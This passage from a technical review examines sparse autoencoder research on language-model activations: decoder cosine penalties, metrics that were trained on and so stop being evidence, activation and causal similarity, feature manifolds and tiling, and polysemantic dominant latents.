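Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalize the sum of squared entries below the diagonal of DᵀD, which for unit-length directions is the sum of squared cosines over all pairs. Their aim is to change one latent without disturbing the others. They prove an upper bound on the average disturbance in an idealized model. When K latents are active with variance v and an intervention adds δ to one latent, the bound is proportional to

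(m − 1)·q·(Kv + δ²)

where q is the mean squared cosine. The proof assumes that the model reads latents with Dᵀ, whereas an SAE uses a separate encoder and a sparsity rule. The Welch floor also limits what the bound can promise. For 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, (m − 1)q is 28.4 for random directions and can't go below 27.4.

They started from a trained TopK SAE of this size for Gemma 2 2B, placed after layer 13, and fine-tuned it on mathematical word problems with γ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. Then they froze the decoder and fine-tuned the language model with the SAE inserted, so that all information at that point had to pass through 20 active latents. The results therefore describe the features of a model that has adapted to its SAE, not those of the original Gemma.

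Miller and colleagues computed the penalty on 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each step. For random directions, the sum would be about 227, or 0.023 after multiplication by the largest γ, and the Welch floor keeps the long-run average above 219. Any given pair appears in the sample only about once every 4,100 steps, so the penalty can do little to separate one particular close pair, but it pushes each latent away from 1,023 others about once every 64 steps. They contrast their "global" penalty with OrtSAE's chunks, but OrtSAE redraws its chunks at every step, so it also reaches all pairs over time, and much more often.

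Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between the four values of γ. This is weak evidence about reconstruction, because the language model was retrained to work with each SAE. Interpretability did not change significantly either. Given a description of a latent, a language model picked the matching text from five candidates 37 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

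To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for men's first names and took 30 problems about a man. They switched off the latent for one name, added the direction for another, and checked whether the new name appeared in the answer. The new name appeared in 62.2 percent of the 3,960 combinations without the penalty and 74.9 percent with the largest γ, while accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B, the new name also appeared more often as γ increased.

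Their other measures of isolation are less convincing. The share of the original answer's text that remains after the swap was 76.3 percent with no penalty, 74.6 and 73.0 percent with the two smaller penalties, and 77.3 percent with the largest. The confidence intervals for no penalty and the largest penalty overlap. The other measure, the divergence between the latents used before and after the swap, was also worse with the smaller penalties than with none. Since they trained one SAE for each γ on Gemma, the intervals reflect variation between examples but not between training runs.

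The largest penalty also reduced the number of latents in use by about a third compared with no penalty. Miller and colleagues suspect that this is inherent in a strict penalty. Some of the cleaner swaps may simply result from having fewer latents that can interfere.

### A penalty between encoder and decoder

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, penalize a different set of inner products. Their SAE has a top level of general latents, such as one for dogs, each with a small SAE of its own for more specific cases, such as breeds. The penalty applies to the top level and is proportional to

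√( Σ_{i≠j} (e_i · d_j)² )

where e_i is an encoder vector. If e_i · d_j is zero, then adding d_j to the activation doesn't change the encoder's input to latent i. Two decoder directions may overlap under this rule, provided that each encoder vector ignores the other latent's direction. Muchane and colleagues hoped that this would discourage redundant latents, such as several for "dog".

The Welch floor still applies when the encoder is separate from the decoder. The matrix of all products e_i · d_j has rank at most n. If every e_i · d_i equals 1, the diagonal adds up to m, and the squared entries of a matrix with this trace and rank add up to at least m²/n. Subtracting the squared diagonal entries, which add up to m, leaves at least m(m − n)/n for the rest, the same minimum as for squared cosines. An encoder could score lower by shrinking its vectors, but its latents would fire too weakly.

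Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty makes latents combine as intended, because they don't know how to measure this. They found that it greatly reduced the number of dead latents, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues observed. Unlike a penalty on decoder directions alone, this penalty moves the encoder vectors of dead latents, which get no gradient from the reconstruction error. This may explain the reduction, because it gives dead latents a chance to fire again.

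### Shared directions instead of close pairs

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, objects to penalties that treat all pairs of latents alike. Two latents may be close because the SAE has blended concepts or because the model stores related features close together, and a cosine penalty pushes both kinds of pair apart. *From Flat to Hierarchical* likewise requires orthogonality only between levels of a hierarchy, not between all features. Levinson describes OrtSAE as acting on all pairs uniformly, but it acts only on nearest neighbours within a chunk, so the objection applies less to OrtSAE than to the all-pairs penalty.

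Levinson instead penalizes latents that a meta-SAE can rebuild from a few shared directions. If d̂_j is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of d_j, the penalty is the average over latents of

exp(−‖d_j − d̂_j‖² / β)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and smaller for a poor one. The setting β controls how quickly it falls. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, which keeps looking for new shared directions as the decoder changes.

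This penalty can detect overlap that is spread over many directions. A latent that combines eight perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of only 0.35 with each of them, but a meta-SAE that has a latent for each of the eight can reconstruct it exactly. The penalty may miss an isolated pair of near-copies, though. Levinson's meta-SAE has 1,800 latents for 20,480 decoder directions, so it is unlikely to use one for a direction that only two SAE latents share.

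Levinson tested nine combinations of γ and β on layer 20 of GPT-2 large. The main outcome was the average absolute correlation between the firing of two latents, with each latent counted as either on or off. All six combinations with γ = 0.1 or 0.3 reduced this correlation, by 1.5 to 7.5 percent. All three with γ = 1 raised it, by 2.6 to 3.8 percent, and also had the largest reconstruction errors. Levinson writes in one place that the effect grows steadily with γ, but the results contradict this. Elsewhere Levinson offers the more plausible explanation that too strong a penalty separates directions whose overlap reflects real structure in the data.

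The best combination, γ = 0.3 and β = 1, increased the squared error by 9.3 percent. With the SAE inserted, the language model's loss was 3.1 percent above normal, compared with 2.5 percent for an SAE without the penalty. The 7.5 percent reduction in co-firing is uncertain because it depends on the choice of baseline. The baseline SAE had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged about 0.00215. The penalized SAE's value of about 0.00210 is only about 2 percent below that average.

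Levinson also asked a language model to use a description of each latent to distinguish real examples of its activity from altered ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6 percent of matched latents improved. In one example, separate latents for the meanings "excessively" and "also" replaced a latent for the word "too". The new latents scored 0.681 and 0.174, both below the original's 0.727, even though the division looks sensible. On Gemma 2 9B the same settings raised the average score by 8.6 percent, but the SAEs had not finished training and the results for co-firing were mixed. Levinson did not train an SAE with a cosine penalty for comparison, so the experiments don't test whether the selective penalty is better than OrtSAE's.

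Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise OrtSAE on different grounds in *C²R*. They argue that absorption makes the wrong latents fire, which a decoder penalty addresses only indirectly. Their own penalty uses the decoder to find each latent's nearest neighbour, then measures how the two latents' activations are spread over a batch. If one latent fires at strengths 3 and 4 on two inputs, its activation vector has length 5. If one latent fires at 3 on the first input and another fires at 4 on the second, their lengths add up to 7. An L1 penalty is 7 in both cases, so it can't discourage the split, but a penalty on the sum of lengths can. Jin and colleagues weight this sum by the squared cosine between the two decoder directions, so it leaves unrelated latents alone. Their proof that the penalty opposes absorption requires a condition that held for 88.1 percent of the 4,555 absorption pairs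 they checked.

### Why a trained-on score stops being evidence

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could use c_dec to look for the right L0 because the SAE's loss didn't directly reward a low c_dec. A penalty strong enough to keep c_dec near its minimum at every L0 would hide the differences that identify the best one. With a large enough γ, the decoder would score almost perfectly even if the SAE had learned nothing from the data. A low cosine in a penalized SAE therefore mostly shows that the penalty worked.

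The same applies to any measure that follows from the penalized one, such as the participation ratio under a penalty on squared cosines. OrtSAE's lower clustering coefficient, which counts triangles of latents with high cosines, also nearly restates its penalty.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) describes a related case in archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder direction as a weighted average of data points. Researchers judged the stability of these SAEs by matching decoder directions across separate runs and averaging the cosine similarities between matched directions. But the runs could start from identical decoders, so a high score might result from the shared initialization rather than from training finding the same features twice.

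The table of OrtSAE's results shows that an SAE trained to have low cosines can still do worse on quality tests than one with higher cosines. OrtSAE has the lowest mean largest cosine of the four designs in both models. The Matryoshka SAE has no cosine penalty and somewhat higher cosines, but its absorption is less than a third of OrtSAE's in Llama and less than a sixth in Gemma, and it removes spurious correlations better.

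Evidence for a penalized SAE has to come from measures that the penalty can't improve directly, such as firing patterns, probes and interventions. Miller and colleagues ran a test of this kind by swapping names, and Korznikov and colleagues ran another by measuring absorption, which fell when they used fewer chunks. Artificial data would allow a stricter test, because researchers could set how much the true features overlap and check whether the penalized decoder recovers their directions or pushes them too far apart.

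## Can a well-spread decoder have bad features, and a crowded one good features?

Cosines, effective rank and uniformity loss depend only on the decoder directions. The quality of a latent also depends on when it fires and on what the rest of the model does with the direction it adds. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that latents can share a direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together, even in an SAE that reconstructs every activation exactly.

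### Direction and firing

To compare when two latents fire, they use the activation similarity

ρ(j, k) = E[z_j z_k] / √(E[z_j²] E[z_k²])

where E is the average over inputs. This is the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations. It lies between 0 and 1 because activations are never negative.

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce the crowded extreme. Let g, a and b be perpendicular unit vectors that stand for the word "the", physics text and mathematics text, so that the activation is either g + a or g + b. Two latents have the same decoder direction, g. The first has the encoder vector g − b, so it fires only on g + a, at strength 1. The second has the encoder vector g − a, so it fires only on g + b, also at strength 1. Two more latents represent a and b. The reconstruction is exact, and the two latents for "the" have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. A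 single latent for "the" would give the same error, L0 and L1 penalty, so both solutions have the same training loss.

At the opposite extreme, suppose the model represents one feature along the diagonal of a plane, and the SAE's decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). On the activation (3, 3), both latents fire at strength 3 and the reconstruction is again exact. The decoder cosine is 0 and the effective rank is 2, the best possible scores, but the activation similarity is 1 and neither latent represents the feature by itself. An L1 penalty discourages this solution because a single latent along the diagonal would fire at 4.24, while these two fire at a total of 6. TopK discourages it only if K is small enough that the second latent displaces one needed for another feature. Trained SAEs are therefore more likely to contain the crowded extreme than the well-spread one, unless their L0 is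 too high.

Absorption falls between the extremes. Suvorikova and colleagues compare an SAE that has absorbed a general feature with one that keeps the general and specific latents separate. The general latent has the same direction in both SAEs, so the damage shows only in its firing. If it loses 30 percent of its squared activation, its activation similarity with its counterpart is √0.7, or 0.84. The specific latent fires identically in both SAEs, but its direction changes. If the two features have equal strength, its decoder cosine with its counterpart is only 0.71.

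### Effects on the model's output

Suvorikova and colleagues also compare what latents do. They subtract one latent's contribution z_j d_j from the activation and record how the model's output changes, for example its scores for the next token. The causal similarity of two latents is the cosine between these changes, taken over all inputs. For small contributions, the change is about −z_j J d_j, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. If J is the same for every input, then

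causal similarity = ρ(j, k) · (Jd_j · Jd_k) / (‖Jd_j‖ ‖Jd_k‖)

The first factor depends on when the latents fire, and the second is the cosine between their directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. Neither factor contains the ordinary decoder cosine, d_j · d_k.

Perpendicular directions can have identical effects. If the later layers use only the sum of the first two coordinates, removing one unit of (1, 0) changes the output as much as removing one unit of (0, 1). Nearly parallel directions can also have opposite effects. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), scaled to length one, have a cosine of 0.98, so a near-copy count with a threshold of 0.9 would include them. If the later layers use only the second coordinate, one latent pushes the output up and the other pushes it down.

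These examples use an extreme J to show what is possible. In a real language model, J changes from input to input, so the exact formula is replaced by an upper bound based on how often the latents fire together and how large their effects are. Two latents can also have low causal similarity and still do the same thing. The two latents for "the" score 0 because they never fire together, even though each would change the output in the same way.

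### The choice of inner product

The second factor in the formula is still a cosine between d_j and d_k, but it uses the inner product aᵀMb, where M = JᵀJ, instead of the ordinary aᵀb. Every angle between decoder directions depends on the choice of inner product.

For example, the feature directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The matrix A with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Multiplying the weights that write an activation by A and the weights that read it by A⁻¹ therefore makes these directions perpendicular without changing the model's outputs, as long as no normalization or other nonlinear step lies between the two sets of weights.

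A similar change to a whole decoder, multiplying D by (DDᵀ)^(−1/2), turns any decoder that spans the space into a tight frame, with a participation ratio of n. The columns no longer have length one, and if their leverages are uneven, rescaling them to length one lowers the participation ratio again. The change still shows that a low participation ratio partly reflects the coordinates in which the model happens to store its activations.

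Decoder columns that are exact copies or exact opposites stay that way under any invertible change of coordinates. Each latent's leverage also stays the same, as long as the columns aren't rescaled afterwards. Moderate cosines, such as 0.3 or 0.6, can change.

The ordinary inner product is right for questions about SAE training, because the reconstruction error weights all directions equally. For example, the cosine of 0.71 that absorption produces follows from minimizing ordinary squared error. JᵀJ would be better for measuring how much two latents interfere in the model's later computation, but researchers would have to estimate it from the model and decide how to average it over inputs.

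### A causal audit of 22 features

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests how often a latent with the right direction has the right effect. The test uses a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues, with 32 features of decreasing importance in eight dimensions, each absent 95 percent of the time. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22.

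The audit covers two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, one with K = 4 and one with K = 13. An average input contains only about 1.1 of the 22 represented features, so K = 13 is far too high. The K = 13 SAE had about 3 percent of the K = 4 SAE's reconstruction error. But averaged over three training runs, only 11 percent of the features had a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.9, compared with 100 percent for K = 4.

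For each feature, the audit takes the latent with the largest absolute cosine to it, presents inputs that contain only that feature, and sets the latent's activation to zero. Ablation specificity is the resulting drop in the feature's output divided by the average absolute change in all the other outputs. The median was 169 for K = 4 and exactly zero for K = 13.

Across both SAEs, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.657, so cosine accounted for about 43 percent of the variance. The correlation also depends on how the calculation handled the 19 of 44 pairs with zero specificity, because zero has no logarithm.

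The zeros came from latents that never fired on 500 inputs containing their feature. This happened for 17 of the 22 features with K = 13 and for two with K = 4. The 17 are 77 percent of all 22 matches, but the paper's abstract wrongly describes them as 77 percent of the features that pass the usual test of recovery. Only one of the 17, with a cosine of 0.92, was above the test's threshold of 0.9, and most of the others were poor matches. The two latents in the K = 4 SAE are more surprising, because both had cosines above 0.9999.

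#### Opposite features

A second audit retrained both SAEs with a procedure that gives identical results on every run. With K = 13, 18 of the 22 features passed the threshold, and three of those had silent latents. With K = 4, all 22 passed and two had silent latents. According to the paper, the qualitative finding held even though the exact counts changed, but a rise from about two recovered features to 18 is a large change for the same settings.

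The retrained SAEs show why the five latents did not fire. The toy network stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions (cosine −0.9998), and the K = 4 SAE learned one latent for both. The audit used absolute cosines, so it counted this latent as a match for each feature, but the latent fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. The other four cases have the same explanation.

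A signed cosine would therefore have revealed these failures without an intervention, by showing that feature 8 had no latent of its own. The paper emphasizes that one can still steer feature 8 through the shared latent, with a specificity of 310, but this requires a negative activation, which the SAE cannot produce.

Without the opposite pairs, there is little evidence for latents that have the right direction but never fire. It consists of the match at 0.92 in the first audit and one at 0.924 in the second. The second match counted as recovered and silent on Windows but not on Linux. The study is also very small, with 22 features, two SAE settings and a single training run of each in the second audit.

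The paper adds a first test on GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts and 16 short texts for each. A concept's direction was the difference between the average activations on eight texts about it and eight other texts. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the concept's direction, and one of these seven latents never fired on its concept. One latent was also the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The test doesn't show whether this latent responds to many unrelated things or the estimated directions share a component unrelated to the concepts.

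#### Under-training that looked like superposition

Overlap can also be a sign of unfinished training. When the toy network had 20 features and 20 dimensions, there was room for each feature to have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, 8 percent of the features still shared dimensions when each was present 5 percent of the time, and 82 percent did when each was present 1 percent of the time. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to settle. The same could happen to rare latents in an SAE. Comparing the decoder at several checkpoints would show whether their overlap is still shrinking.

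### Related concepts and matching pursuit

A crowded decoder may also be correct. Related concepts, such as breeds of dog, may lie close together in the model, and an SAE that represents them faithfully will have high cosine similarity between their decoder vectors.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests this on artificial data with 20 known directions arranged as a tree. Eleven are parents, and three of the parents have three children each. Parents and children are perpendicular, while siblings overlap by an adjustable amount. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs reproduced the overlap between siblings but tilted the children toward their parents, as in absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but spread the siblings too far, giving them negative cosines that the true directions did not have.

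The paper's own design, MP-SAE, recovered both kinds of structure as long as the siblings did not overlap too strongly. Its encoder uses matching pursuit. After choosing a latent with direction d, it subtracts that latent's contribution from the remainder r. The new remainder is perpendicular to d, because d · (r − (d · r)d) = 0. An exact copy of d then has an inner product of zero with the new remainder, so choosing it next would leave the remainder unchanged.

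Matching pursuit reduces the error in the example of three directions 120 degrees apart. On the activation (1.5, 0.87), the one-step encoder missed feature 2 and left a squared error of 0.75. Matching pursuit also starts with latent 1 at strength 1.5, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.87). The inner product of this remainder with d_2 is 0.75, so latent 2 fires next and the squared error falls to 0.19. A third step returns to latent 1, raises it to 1.875 and reduces the error to 0.05. Further steps approach the true strengths of 2 and 1.

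MP-SAE can therefore tolerate more overlap in its decoder. On activations from several vision models, its decoders had higher cumulative coherence than standard SAE decoders overall, but lower cumulative coherence among latents that fired on the same input. MP-SAE also explained more variance at the same L0. It would have ranked as the worse dictionary on a measure over the whole decoder, even though the overlap that can interfere on any single input was smaller.

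The paper also reports the effective rank of the co-activation matrix ZᵀZ, which grew steadily with the number of active latents for MP-SAE but levelled off for standard SAEs. It presents this growth as a sign that the SAE is separating more of the model's structure. But splitting can also raise this rank, just as it raises Bereska and colleagues' count of effective features. Splitting may explain the growth here, since Choi and colleagues found MP-SAE especially prone to duplicates. Lower reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are better either, because in the causal audit the SAE with the lower error had the worse features.

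### Curved features

Some features need several overlapping latents because they don't lie along a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as age, temperature, colour and the days of the week. They found that the activations for each concept formed a smooth curve or surface, which they call a manifold. When they moved an activation along such a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the model appears to use the manifold's shape.

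An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the manifold, and their activations give the position on it. In tiling, each latent is active on only one stretch of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues prove that, in an idealized model, accurate reconstruction implies capture if k latents span the space and the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), which restates Donoho and Elad's condition. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. An ordinary SAE cannot meet this limit if the circle is centred on the origin. Because its activations are never negative, it needs at least three directions to reach every point, and among any three directions in a plane, at least one pair has an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more. An SAE that represented such a circle perfectly would therefore have a coherence of at least 0.5.

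Tiling produces much higher cosines. The table shows evenly spaced latents around a circle, with only the best latent active at each point.

| Latents on the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 29% |
| 7 | 0.62 | 6.5% |
| 12 | 0.87 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.6% |
| 48 | 0.99 | 0.1% |

Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the squared error to about a quarter, so adding neighbours lowers the error of an SAE with spare latents. With 24 latents, each would count as a near-copy at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, although they respond to different parts of the circle. Their participation ratio is 2 however many there are.

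*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version. Suppose a feature fills ℓ dimensions and takes every direction within some small cone, while at most K latents may fire for it, with K less than ℓ. To keep every error below ε, the number of latents must grow at least in proportion to

(t/ε)^((ℓ − K)/K)

where t is the length of the activation. For a circle and one active latent the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many latents. In three dimensions it takes four times as many. When K reaches ℓ, a set of ℓ perpendicular directions is enough if strengths may be negative.

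Even then, an L1 penalty rewards extra latents. In the triangle, a point midway between two directions needs both latents at strength 1, for a total of 2, whereas a dedicated latent would need only strength 1. The paper proves that adding a suitable direction to a perpendicular basis always lowers the L1 loss when the penalty is small enough and the strengths are optimal. The proof does not extend to TopK.

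The names of months form a ring in layer 8 of Mistral-7B. The paper selected 77 SAE latents that respond to these names, and the 12 largest contributors supplied only 28 percent of the group's activation. The paper's own design replaces each decoder direction with a small subspace, one of which contained the whole ring in calendar order. This design also reduced absorption, but it reconstructed activations less well in an equal-budget comparison on GPT-2.

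#### Cosines do not identify the groups

Latents that tile the same manifold do not always have similar decoder directions, so cosines cannot reliably identify them. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Decoder cosines failed to sort the latents into these groups, but two measures based on firing did much better. One was how often a latent fires when another does. The other came from an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents promotes or suppresses each other's firing after accounting for all the other latents.

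The result comes from only nine latents, and the way they were chosen may have affected it. In another test, Bhalla and colleagues picked latents one at a time by how much of the remaining variance each explained. If they chose the nine in the same way, the procedure would have avoided near-copies. Still, the result is a reason not to use cosines alone to decide which latents belong together, because latents on distant parts of a curve can be almost perpendicular.

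Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of capture and tiling in the five types of SAE they trained. The SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct a manifold well than its dimensions required, and the latents overlapped irregularly. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, firing for one year in each decade, while others responded to the decade. Many different tilings can describe the same curve equally well, which might explain some of the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in one training run but not in others.

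#### Whether tiling is a fault

Someone who wants one latent per concept will still regard tiling as a failure. To switch off the concept of months, they would have to find dozens of latents. Steering with one of them is also unreliable because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, pushing the activation along a single local direction moves it off the curve.

Tiling may also use up latents that rarer features need. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models training as dividing latents among features. It assumes that the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that a feature's loss falls as k^−β when it gets k latents. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that get any latent grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)), where m is the total number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, ten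 times as many latents would cover only about six times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured α and β for a language model. When they trained SAEs on points that lay exactly on a circle, the loss kept improving slightly up to dozens of latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the origin, the SAEs did not tile, and extra latents soon stopped helping. Real features vary in strength, so the second case may be more realistic. Michaud and colleagues expect cosines close to 1 between neighbouring latents where tiling is heavy, so nearest-neighbour cosines could help locate it. Researchers would then have to check firing patterns to see whether the neighbours cover different parts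 of a manifold or duplicate one another.

A feature can also split across several latents without affecting the decoder's cosine similarities. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) studied SAEs for DINOv2, a vision model that divides an image into patches. A latent for grass might not fire on some patches of a lawn, where other latents fire instead. The researchers attribute this partly to the training loss, which sums a separate loss for each patch. Shuffling an image's patches would leave this loss unchanged, so it does not favor a latent that covers a connected region.

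Their remedy adds a term that encourages neighbouring patches to use the same latents, while a separate part of the code handles edges and small objects. On artificial data, it improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, the latents matched whole objects and regions better, but reconstruction was somewhat worse. A penalty on decoder cosines could not have addressed this cause directly, because the cosines don't depend on whether a latent fires on a connected region or on scattered patches.

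### Polysemantic and redundant latents

A latent is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that averages over all latents hide the most harmful cases, because a few latents account for much of an SAE's activity. They measure a latent's dominance as its average share of the total activation on an input. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8 percent of the activation, and in some SAEs more than 30 percent.

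Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and report that the most dominant latents are systematically harder to interpret than the rest and more redundant, meaning that other latents have nearly identical decoder directions. An SAE can therefore look good on average while its most important latents are polysemantic.

Unweighted measures of crowding can miss these latents too. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, any ten latents appear in only about 0.1 percent of all pairs. If pairs were weighted by their latents' shares of the activation, ten latents with a combined share of 7.8 percent would account for about 15 percent of the mean.

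Zhang and Wang also found that dominance rises as L0 falls. For SAEs on GPT-2 small, this held in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design. They ask whether stronger sparsity divides features more finely or mostly concentrates activity in a few latents. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since each latent's share grows when fewer others are active. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that mixing at low L0 did the most damage to the latents for frequent features, which could make the same latents both dominant and polysemantic.

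Dominant latents are both more redundant and harder to interpret, but this does not show that a close neighbour predicts polysemanticity, because frequent firing could cause both problems. The SAE has more to gain from splitting a latent for a common feature, and that latent also has more chances to pick up unrelated features. Researchers would have to compare equally dominant latents with and without close neighbours to find out whether geometry adds any information.
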